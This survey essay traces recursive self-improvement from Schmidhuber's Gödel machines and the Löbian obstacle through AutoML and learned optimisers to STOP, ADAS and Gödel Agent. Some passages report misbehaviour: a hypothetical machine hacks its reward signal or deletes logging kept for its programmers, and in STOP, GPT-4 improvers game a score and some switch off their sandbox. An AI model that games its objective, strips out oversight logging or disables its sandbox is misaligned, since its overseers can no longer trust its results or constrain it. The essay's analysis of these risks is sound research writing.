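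In one experiment, the learner received random numbers x, y and z and had to compute a function of them to within 0.0001. The functions got harder as it improved, from x + y up to (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials it could compute the hardest one almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and his colleagues estimated that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. The learner made about 500,000 changes to itself and kept only about 200. It used its self-modifying instruction much more often early on than when there was little left to learn.

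This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. Random search is a weak baseline, though, because the learner also practised on the easier functions. A fairer control would have given a fixed learning rule the same sequence of functions.

A maze experiment in the same paper does isolate the effect of undoing changes. The learning rule was fixed, and the program had to find up to seven goals while keeping what it had learned as new goals appeared. The program took 1.82 million steps without the success-story algorithm, which undoes changes, and 873,000 with it.

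### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

The success-story algorithm has to try a change before it can reject it, so the time spent on a bad change is lost. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), followed by a book chapter in 2007, proposed a design that needs a proof before it makes any change. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements in a formal system could refer to themselves.

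The machine starts with a program made up of two parts that share the computer's time. One is a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a better program. The proof searcher has a set of axioms, covering:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the computer's memory
- what rewards and costs the machine receives
- what its programmers know or assume about the environment
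- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and logic
- the machine's own initial program
- the utility function, which defines what counts as success.

Including the program's own code isn't circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing itself. A typical utility function is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

> u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

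Here s is the machine's state, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step, and T is the end of the machine's life. The expectation E depends on the axioms that describe the environment.

The proof searcher runs many small programs that try to build proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something observed in the machine's memory, so a false step can't slip in. They also write candidate replacement code, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The search succeeds when it proves a target theorem about this code:

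> u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The machine runs *switchprog* at time t₁ if the switchbit is 1 and keeps its present program if it is 0. In words, the theorem is that the machine can expect more utility from switching at t₁ than from continuing as it is, which includes searching further for something better.

If there is still time before t₁, the machine sets the bit, waits and hands control to the new code. This code can rewrite the problem solver, the proof searcher and the axioms, but not parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. The process is recursive because a faster proof searcher would then look for the next rewrite.

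### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Under that assumption, if the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. The proof is short. Continuing to run the current code includes every rewrite the machine might find later, so a rewrite that has higher utility than continuing also has higher utility than waiting for those.

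The same reasoning applies to a rewrite's later effects. If the new code would go on to make harmful changes, they would lower its expected utility and make the target theorem false.

A rewrite can be "globally optimal" in this sense even if a much better program exists that the proof searcher would never find. The theorem doesn't establish how long a proof will take, or that the machine will ever find one. Schmidhuber points out that for some environments and utility functions, no target theorem is provable. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also distinguishes proving an improvement in utility from proving that an agent can solve tasks beyond its available resources.

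The theorem doesn't guarantee that searching for proofs is worthwhile either. Suppose a machine runs for 1,000,000 steps and takes 100 steps per task, so it would complete 10,000 tasks if it never searched. A rewrite would cut each task to 90 steps, but finding the proof takes 150,000 steps. That leaves 850,000 steps, enough for 9,444 tasks at the new speed, which is 556 fewer than without the search.

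Once the machine has the proof, switching is still the right choice, because the old program would complete only 8,500 tasks in the time left. The optimality theorem holds, but the machine still completes fewer tasks in total than one that never searched. The search raises the total only if it takes less than a tenth of the machine's lifetime. With a lifetime of 2,000,000 steps, the machine would complete 556 more tasks with the same search than without it.

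A Gödel machine could also prove that it should spend less time searching, which Schmidhuber lists among the simplest possible rewrites, but finding that proof would also take computing time.

### The cost of proofs and the limits of axioms

Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher gives each proof-building program a share of the time that shrinks as the program gets longer. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one step in every 10²⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the whole search takes about 10²³ steps, or roughly 3,200 years at a trillion steps per second.

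Mathematically, this search is still within a constant factor of the fastest possible one. Schmidhuber criticises earlier methods by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter because their optimality guarantees leave out enormous constant factors. He argues that a Gödel machine could do better because it can rewrite its own searcher and reuse methods from earlier proofs. Neither ability helps until the machine has found its first proof.

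Programmers can make the first proof easier by adding useful theorems as axioms. They could also start with a stronger proof searcher, since the optimality theorem holds for any searcher. Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at Toronto, objects in his notes on the design that the difficulty lies in the searcher, and that assuming a good one "almost feels like cheating".

Some proofs are easy. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the problem solver begins with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing, even though pressing a lever would earn the maximum reward immediately. A short proof shows that the machine should stop setting up and press the lever.

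Most useful changes to a learning system aren't like this. Suppose an engineer wants to replace a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The hardware axioms determine what the new network will do with any given input, but not which inputs will arrive. The machine therefore needs assumptions about the world to prove that the new weights will earn more reward.

Schmidhuber's answer is to include those assumptions and the rules of probability, and to prove theorems about expected reward. This works formally, but the proof is only as good as the assumptions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about proof-based agents in general, which must assume a prior distribution over environments. It adds that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic.

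*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) drops the proof requirement for this reason. Its framework accepts a change if there is enough statistical evidence that it improves a specified score, and limits the risk of wrongly accepting changes over the whole run. The Darwin Gödel Machine moves further from proof and just tests its changes on benchmarks.

### Why a proof system can't vouch for itself

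Even with unlimited computing power and correct axioms, a proof-based machine has trouble approving a successor that reasons the way it does. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares worked on this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Their 2014 paper, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describes an agent that takes a safe default action unless it can prove, in a formal system T, that an alternative is at least as good.

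Suppose this agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule, also uses T, and is better at finding proofs. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that it will depart from its default only when T proves that doing so is at least as good. To approve the successor, the agent needs one more step:

> If T proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is at least as good as the default.

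This seems harmless, but the agent has to prove it inside T. Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, makes that impossible for any useful T:

> If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

Let φ be "this action is at least as good as the default". If T could prove the step above for every action, it would also prove that every action is at least as good as the default, including disastrous ones. So if T proves only true statements, it can't prove the step, and the agent can't use this argument to approve the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

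The agent can still accept a particular action if it has the proof, but it can't accept in advance whatever its successor will prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can't show that its own proofs of a statement would be reliable unless it can already prove the statement. This seriously limits self-improvement, because the reason for building a better proof searcher is to find proofs you don't have yet.

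Adding the missing step as an axiom creates a worse problem. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent's only goal is for a button to be pressed eventually. The agent reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or prove that it will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

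They argue that Gödel machines face the Löbian obstacle too, even when comparing a rewrite with staying the same. The machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that, if it carries on without the rewrite, its future self will use a contradiction to "prove" anything and happen to choose the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that the rewrite is strictly better.

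This doesn't rule out every rewrite. In the lever example, carrying on wastes at least one step that could have earned the maximum reward, so switching is better even if the unchanged machine would behave perfectly from then on. But the rewrites that matter most for recursive self-improvement are those whose value depends on good reasoning later.

### Partial answers

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, like tiles repeating across a floor. One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system. T₀ is a standard system, and T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, but after seven rewrites the agents reach T₀, and this method can't justify another rewrite.

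Fallenstein avoided running out of systems by using an endless sequence of sound ones, each of which can prove the next one sound for certain kinds of statement. These statements have the form "X holds at every time step t", where a computer could check X at each step. For example, X could be "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Fallenstein and Soares adapted this to agents that maximise discounted reward, which gives less weight to the distant future. They still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

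*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) takes a different approach, in which the first agent lets the second think but not act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The program would have less freedom than a Gödel machine, but programmers would have somewhere to put a safeguard.

Other researchers have changed how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two that don't. Probabilities might also help, since Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But an early probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues turned out to have the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

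*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves some simple results about agents that maximise expected utility. One such agent chooses its whole policy, meaning its response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. If its utility is affected only by its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could choose a policy that produces the same behaviour without any modification.

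The paper calls this result "not very satisfying", because the agent never has to rely on a later version's reasoning. The second result covers an agent that chooses one action at a time, but assumes that the agent's choices never work against each other. The paper describes the results as mathematical sketches, far from practical use.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, led the work on building a real Gödel machine. He and Schmidhuber presented designs at a conference in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). In MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), he said an actual implementation was "currently ongoing work". He was optimistic because methods for automated reasoning were maturing.

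More recent work has mostly adapted the idea. Wu and colleagues tested their statistical version in numerical and synthetic experiments, measuring how often it accepted bad changes, how many improvements it kept and how much overhead the checking added. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a self-improvement scheme for language models and argues that it is formally equivalent to a Gödel machine, so that the optimality theorem applies to it too. If it does, the theorem has the same limits there.

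The original design has therefore produced theorems but no measured gains. There has been no self-rewriting run, so there are no successive scores to show whether its improvements compound, and nothing to compare with a baseline whose improver is frozen.

### Which goals a proof preserves

A Gödel machine can rewrite its own utility function, but only if it first proves that the change is useful according to the current one. Schmidhuber uses this to answer the worry that the machine might switch to a "bogus" utility function that promises huge rewards. Judged by the current function, such a switch would normally waste the machine's remaining life.

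The proof requirement protects the formal utility function, which may not be what the programmers meant. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, total reward goes up by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11". If the programmers intended that signal to mean a finished task, but the machine could trigger it some other way, the machine could hack its objective with a valid proof that doing so increases utility. Schmidhuber also notes that a machine that earns the most by repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

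The same applies to safeguards. Suppose a machine spends 1% of its running time keeping a log for its programmers, and its utility function counts only completed tasks. Removing the logging code would let it complete more tasks, so it will remove the code if it finds a proof of this. To prevent that, the programmers would have to include the log's value in the utility function or put the logging code where the machine can't rewrite it.

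## AutoML: searching for architectures and learning algorithms, 2016–2023

In automated machine learning (AutoML), a program tries a design, trains it and measures how well it works. It relies on these measurements, whereas a Gödel machine would need a proof before it changed anything. From 2016 researchers, many of them at Google, used this method to automate three parts of their own job: the search for neural network architectures, for whole learning algorithms, and for optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training.

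The search programs were machine learning programs too, so a good result could in principle improve the next search. That only happens if somebody puts the result back into the search program, and the gains only compound if the next search then goes faster with the same compute.

### Neural architecture search

A network's architecture is its layout: how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Training sets the weights but leaves the layout alone. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a loop to choose the layout:

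1. A controller, itself a small neural network, writes a description of a new network one choice at a time. For image networks, the choices included the height and width of each filter and the number of filters in each layer.
2. The system builds that network and trains it from scratch for 50 passes through the data.
3. The network's accuracy on 5,000 images kept out of its training determines the controller's reward.
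4. A learning rule adjusts the controller's weights, so that choices that led to high rewards become more likely.

The learning rule, called REINFORCE, is a standard one. For a batch of m networks, it changes the controller's weights θ in this direction:

> (1/m) × Σ (Rₖ − b) × ∇ log P(network k; θ)

Here Rₖ is the reward for network k, b is a running average of earlier results, and P is the probability that the controller gave to that network. The update raises the probability of networks that score above the average and lowers it for those below. Zoph and Le cubed the accuracy to get the reward, which widens the gap between good networks. For example, accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.

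They tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It ran on 800 GPUs, training 800 networks at a time and 12,800 in total. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), a later paper from the same group by Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, gives the running time as 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two weeks, which would be 11,200 GPU-days.

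The best network the search found had an error rate of 4.47%. The researchers then added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error rate to 3.65%, close to the 3.46% of the best human design in their comparison.

The controller got better at proposing networks during the run, but the gain was first-order. A fixed, human-designed rule made all the changes to the controller, and the image networks it found couldn't propose other networks.

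Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, the repeating unit in a network that reads text word by word. The new cell lowered the best perplexity on a standard language benchmark from 66.0 to 62.4 (perplexity is roughly how many words the model is still choosing between, so lower is better). This was the one result they could have used in the search itself, because their controller was also a recurrent network, built from an older human-designed cell called the LSTM. They tried the new cell on other language tasks, including translation, but reported no search with a controller built from it.

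### How the cost fell

Zoph and colleagues reduced the compute needed for the next system, NASNet, by searching only for two small blocks of layers. People decided how to stack copies of these blocks into a full network. The search took four days on 500 GPUs. The blocks also worked on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, where the biggest network built from them reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published human design.

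NASNet also comes closest to feedback in this line of work. Zoph and colleagues say the recurrent cell from the first search partly inspired the new search space. But human designers made that connection and changed several other things at once, so it's impossible to tell whether the earlier cell helped.

The first system trained every candidate from scratch, recorded its accuracy and threw the weights away. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, avoided this waste by treating every candidate as a path through one big network, so that candidates using the same part shared its weights. Their system, ENAS, alternated between training the shared weights and training the controller, which was still an LSTM. Each search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU.

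*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) removed the controller. At each connection in the network, DARTS runs all the candidate operations and takes a weighted average of their outputs. If three operations have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax formula turns these into weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the scores can vary continuously, DARTS can adjust them by gradient descent, like the network's own weights. At the end it keeps the operations with the highest weights.

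| System | Search cost (GPU-days) | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First system, 2016 | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet, 2017 | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS, 2018 | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, 2018 | 4 | 2.76% |

The GPUs differed, and the DARTS figure leaves out one GPU-day for choosing the best of four runs, but the GPU time needed for a search still fell several thousandfold in two years. It would be a spectacular result if a self-improving program had done this to itself, but people came up with the blocks, the shared weights and the gradient method.

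The error rates are not directly comparable because the three later systems trained their final networks with cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Cutout is separate from the architecture search, but without it the same NASNet network would have an error rate of 3.41%, three-quarters of a point higher than its entry in the table.

### How much the search contributed

Picking architectures at random is the obvious baseline. In Zoph and Le's language experiments, the controller found better cells than random search did. The gap was smaller for NASNet, where random search did only slightly worse than the controller on CIFAR-10. The systems that followed used less compute but had much weaker random baselines, with just one random network for ENAS and 24 for DARTS. Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search a fair budget in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture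 Search*.

Their first version trained many random networks briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this. It tried more than 700 networks in 9 GPU-days, and the best had an average error of 3.03%, compared with 3.29% for the 24-network baseline. Their second version used weight sharing, as ENAS did, but still picked architectures at random. Its error was 2.85%, compared with 2.78% when they ran DARTS themselves, and each method took about 10 GPU-days. On the language benchmark it beat DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.9.

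The results also depended partly on luck. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search on the language task with different seeds, it scored 56.5, which would have put it behind DARTS. They also checked 12 architecture search papers from leading conferences, and none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) tested how much eight neural architecture search (NAS) methods improved accuracy on five image datasets. For each combination of method and dataset, they compared eight networks found by the method with eight random ones from the same search space, all trained in the same way. In 13 of the 40 cases, the searched networks did worse on average than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from searching was 0.69 percentage points.

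They then trained random networks from the DARTS search space with different recipes. The most elaborate recipe, which had longer training, wider layers and several tricks like cutout, raised accuracy by more than 3 points over the plainest one. With it, the best of eight random networks came within 0.25 points of the record.

The people who designed the search space had already ruled out most of the bad networks, so a search could gain little over picking a network at random. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from the space, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the scores by only 0.18 points.

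This is a problem for recursive self-improvement as well as for architecture search. If a sophisticated search method barely beats random search, improving the method can't speed up the next search much. A self-improving system would need a search space where a better method makes a bigger difference.

### AutoML-Zero

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) built a search space like that in *AutoML-Zero* by removing most of the human-designed parts. Their system had to build the whole learning algorithm, including the model and the way it learns, from basic mathematical operations.

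Each candidate is a short program with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer for an example, and Learn uses the correct answer to adjust the memory. The memory holds single numbers, vectors and matrices. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations typically learned by the end of high school, such as multiplying two numbers or taking a sine. Real and colleagues left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

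To score a program, the system runs Predict and Learn on each training example in turn, then runs Predict alone on new examples. The search is a simple form of evolution. It starts with a population of empty programs and repeats these steps:

1. Remove the oldest program.
2. Pick ten programs at random and copy the best of them.
3. Usually mutate the copy, by adding or removing an instruction, rewriting a whole function at random, or changing what an instruction reads or writes.
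4. Add the copy to the population.

Good programs are very rare in this search space. Even for fitting a straight line using only the necessary operations, only about one random program in ten million did as well as a standard method. Evolutionary search was about five times as efficient as random search on that task, and the gap grew on harder ones. On nonlinear problems, random search found nothing.

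In one early test, the system had to evolve a program that predicted the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. When there was only one such network to imitate, the evolved program stored that network's weights as constants, which gave a good score without any learning. That shortcut failed with 100 different networks, and evolution produced backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight contributed to an error. Real and colleagues had restricted the operations to ones that a network of this kind needs, which made backpropagation much easier to rediscover.

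The main experiments used the longer list of operations and small tasks made from CIFAR-10, such as distinguishing two kinds of object. Each experiment ran 10,000 processes for five days, or about 137 years on a single processor core. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a simple two-layer neural network on pairs of classes the search hadn't used.

The best program added noise to its inputs, kept its weight updates to a standard size and used the sum of its past weights to make predictions. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques. On full-size images it scored 84.06%, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network that Real and colleagues had tuned using as much computing as the whole search. The equal computing makes this an unusually fair comparison, though both scores are far below those of modern image networks. The programs couldn't express convolutions,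 the main operation in most image networks at the time.

Real and colleagues cite Lenat's and Schmidhuber's self-improving programs as forerunners, but say they "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement". Their evolutionary search never changed its own mutation rules. Starting later searches from the evolved neural network instead of from empty programs saved time, but the network played no part in running those searches. People also had to analyze the winning programs by hand, since a useful setting might be hidden in an expression that happened to have the right value.

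### Optimisers that train optimisers

Optimisers come closer to real recursion. The simplest one, gradient descent, works out which direction would reduce the network's error and takes a small step that way:

> new weights = old weights − α × gradient

The number α is the learning rate, which people usually tune for each task. Adam, the usual hand-designed optimiser, also keeps running averages of past gradients. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network U, which has weights θ of its own:

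> new weights = old weights − U(gradient, other information; θ)

Training θ takes two nested loops. The inner loop uses the learned optimiser to train an ordinary network, and the outer loop adjusts θ to make the next inner loop go better. The outer loop also needs an optimiser, normally Adam. But the learned optimiser is itself a neural network, and it trains neural networks, so it could replace Adam in the outer loop.

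In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used Adam to train an optimiser on about 6,000 small tasks, using 1,024 multi-core machines in parallel. They then used the finished optimiser to train new optimisers from scratch, which they compared to a compiler becoming complete enough to compile itself.

For the first 10,000 outer steps, the learned optimiser trained new optimisers about as well as Adam did. After that the new optimisers got worse, probably because the learned optimiser had itself been trained only on runs of up to 10,000 steps. So the product of one search was used to run the next, but it did not make the next search any faster.

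Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, did without Adam from the start. They gave ten learned optimisers random weights and had them train each other. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks. It kept the better one's weights and the optimiser that had been training it, then half the time replaced that trainer with another from the group.

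At first the optimisers learned slowly or not at all, since all their trainers were useless. After some days they matched Adam with one fixed learning rate for every task. This sped up the training of the whole group, and by the end they beat Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task. The run lasted ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores. If it used all of them, it took nearly 14,000 core-years.

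This is the best case for compounding in AutoML. The optimisers really did train each other, and their progress sped up without any extra hardware. But there are several problems with reading much into it:

- A random optimiser barely learns, so a group that starts there and learns at all is almost bound to speed up. The important question is what happens after it passes Adam, and the run ended soon after that.
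- Metz and colleagues didn't report an equally expensive run with Adam doing the outer training. It might have reached the same point sooner.
- The final scores come from the same collection of tasks that the optimisers trained on.
- The selection procedure and the design of the optimisers' own networks stayed fixed throughout.

Learned optimisers can also have biases that nobody designed. In the 2020 paper, Metz and colleagues tested theirs by minimising ½(x − y)², for which every point on the line x = y is equally good. Adam went to the nearest point on the line. The learned optimiser also moved towards the line, but drifted along it towards x = y = 0. This bias is probably harmless, since favouring small weights often helps. But the researchers said they had no good way to identify their optimiser's other biases, and they advised care in using it. They also mentioned a suggestion that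 learned optimisers could gradually pull a future general AI away from its creators' intentions, though they didn't see an immediate danger in their own work.

### VeLO and what came after

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) instead used a large amount of compute to train *VeLO*, a single general-purpose optimiser. Training ran on between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, a total of roughly 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 300 years on one chip.

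VeLO trained faster than Adam on all 83 fairly small test tasks, even though Adam's learning rate was tuned for each task. Judged by how many steps Adam needed to catch up, VeLO was more than four times as fast on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. It also usually beat a stronger hand-designed optimiser that had 1,000 tuning attempts per task, although by less.

If VeLO cut the compute for every training run by three-quarters, it would have to replace about 5,300 TPU-months of training with Adam to save the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it. This estimate is generous, because each VeLO step also takes some extra compute.

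*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that users must specify the number of training steps in advance, although VeLO's makers say it needs no tuning. VeLO is also designed only to reach a low error at the end of training. Before then, the error can level off or, in extreme cases, rise, so stopping a run early is risky.

VeLO's large advantage over Adam also shrinks when Adam is better tuned. *PyLO* (2025) compared the two over 150,000 steps, using a standard schedule to lower Adam's learning rate over time. VeLO was roughly level with Adam overall and ahead in some tests. µLO, a learned optimiser that needs much less compute, became unstable early in these long runs.

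VeLO's training tasks included training other learned optimisers, which is what recursion would require. However, the main benchmarks only measure how well it trains ordinary models, not whether it would reduce the compute needed to search for its own successor.

People have since greatly reduced the compute that search needs and, as with architecture search, they did so through their own ideas about how to set up the problem. *Celo2* (2026) describes an optimiser that beats VeLO on large tasks, including a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, after orders of magnitude less training. The paper attributes the field's slow progress mainly to optimisers that fail on tasks unlike the ones they trained on. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) works at a still smaller scale, with an optimiser that has 37,389 parameters and trained on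 four small combinations of network and dataset. The tests use it on language and vision models of kinds it had never trained.

Architecture search has been moving to language models. *LM-Searcher* (2025) encodes each architecture as a string of numbers and uses a language model, either off-the-shelf or trained specially for searching, to generate promising candidates. *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) also uses a language model to search for architectures, while AlphaEvolve and other systems use language models to search through code. A language model starts with far more knowledge of network design than Zoph and Le's controller, which began with random weights. But most of that knowledge comes from human writing, and finding a better image network doesn't make the language model any better at searching.

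## Language models that rewrite their own programs, prompts and weights, 2023–2025

A program that uses a language model to improve other code can also use it to improve its own code. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The process changed only the scaffold that called GPT-4, not the model itself. Over the next two years, other researchers let language models rewrite whole agents, and then the models' own weights.

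### STOP and the meta-utility

STOP starts with a short program written by people, called the seed improver. It takes a piece of code, a utility function that scores the code, and a language model. It asks the model for several improved versions, scores them and returns the best one:

> s′ = I(u, s, L)

Here, s is the original code, u is the utility function, L is the language model, I is the improver and s′ is the new code.

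The improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself if there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues call this score the meta-utility. It runs an improver on a set D of ordinary tasks and averages the scores of the code that comes out:

> û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L))

If an improver's five solutions score 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, its meta-utility is 65%. In each round t, the current improver receives its own code and tries to raise this number:

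> I(t) = I(t−1)[û, I(t−1), L]

The improver from round one writes the improver for round two, so the process is recursive, at least for the scaffold. But the meta-utility measures only how well an improver improves ordinary code. STOP assumes that an improver that does this well will also be good at rewriting improvers, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine later assumed that agents that code well are good at editing themselves.

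The main test was learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks some of the positions in a string of ten bits, and a label shows whether those positions contain an odd or even number of 1s, though some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the labels of new strings from labelled examples. GPT-4 didn't see this task when it rewrote the improver, so it couldn't tailor the improver directly to parity problems.

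In five runs of STOP with GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds, starting from about 61% with the seed improver. A simple hand-written improver that kept the best version and retried until it had used up its budget scored 64.2%, so some of STOP's gain may come from using more of the allowed model calls. The experiment had no baseline in which the improver stayed fixed, and three rounds are too few to show whether the gains compounded.

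GPT-4 came up with several well-known search methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps a few of the best versions and develops each further. In one case of objective hacking, a program scored over 1,000% accuracy by returning its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. A small fraction of the improvers GPT-4 proposed also switched off a sandbox meant to restrict them.

The best evidence that the improver really got better comes from held-out tasks. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the stronger improvers after four rounds and used it, unchanged, on five new problems:

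| Task | Original code | After the seed improver | After the rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between strings in a grid | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The rewritten improver did better on all five, though only slightly on the facilities problem. It was a single improver, chosen because it had done well, so an average one would probably gain less.

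With weaker models, the same process made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell over the rounds, and only 12% of the 25 runs improved by at least 3%. The score fell more slowly with Mistral's Mixtral model because many of its changes were small and harmless, such as improved documentation.

GPT-3.5 often generated reasonable strategies but implemented them badly. One strategy replaced bits of text at random, with a small chance of changing each line. This did little damage to a short solution but could easily break the longer improver, for much the same reason that Eurisko struggled to edit long pieces of Lisp. GPT-3.5's initial score of 65% was higher than GPT-4's, so a better initial score didn't mean that a model was better at rewriting its improver.

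### ADAS: a fixed improver that designs agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), left the improver alone. Their method, Meta Agent Search, uses GPT-4 as a "meta agent" that writes other agents in Python. It works like this:

1. The archive starts with a few standard hand-designed agents and their scores.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an interesting new design and writes the code for it. It then checks twice that the design is new.
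3. The system tests the agent on validation questions, and the meta agent gets up to five chances to fix errors.
4. The agent and its score go into the archive, and the process repeats.

The meta agent's code never changes, so its improvements are first-order, but it has more useful material to work with as the archive grows. In a run on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the best agent combined ideas about feedback from rounds 5, 11 and 12, even though those ideas hadn't scored especially well when they first appeared. It solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent.

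Some of the designs also worked on other tests. An agent found using a multilingual maths test scored 69.5% on a different set of maths problems, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. It scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test, at 62.4% against 65.9%, but the difference is within the margin of error.

Hu and colleagues pointed out that the meta agent is itself an agent, so the method could be used to improve it, but they left this for future work. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) names two other methods, AutoFlow and Weak-for-Strong, that use the same cycle of sampling and evaluating.

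### Gödel Agent: editing code while it runs

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, put the improver within the agent's reach. In each round, the agent can change both π, its method for solving tasks, and I, its improver:

> π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)[π(t), I(t), r(t), g]

Here r is the agent's score and g is the goal, which stays the same. Gödel Agent runs as a Python program that can read its own functions in memory and replace them without restarting. Despite its name, it doesn't prove anything. At each step GPT-4o decides whether to inspect the code, test it, change it or call the improvement function again.

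Yin and colleagues ran six separate attempts of up to 30 rounds each on each of four tests. GPT-4o made the changes and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. The table compares the results with Meta Agent Search and the best hand-designed agent. The last column shows runs in which the agent could use other models. The reading score measures overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

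| Test | Best hand-designed | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent | Gödel Agent, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| Multilingual maths (MGSM) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

The agent got its high unrestricted scores mainly by calling stronger models such as GPT-4o. That is a sensible way to solve the tasks, but it doesn't show that the agent became better at improving itself, and it breaks the fixed-compute condition.

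In the restricted runs, only the maths result was clearly ahead of Meta Agent Search. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Yin and colleagues copied the other systems' scores from the ADAS paper, which used an older model as the improver. The winning maths program simply asks GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step answers, tells it to check each step, and picks the most common answer. This is close to a standard hand-designed method that scored only 28.2%, so it's hard to tell where the large gain came from.

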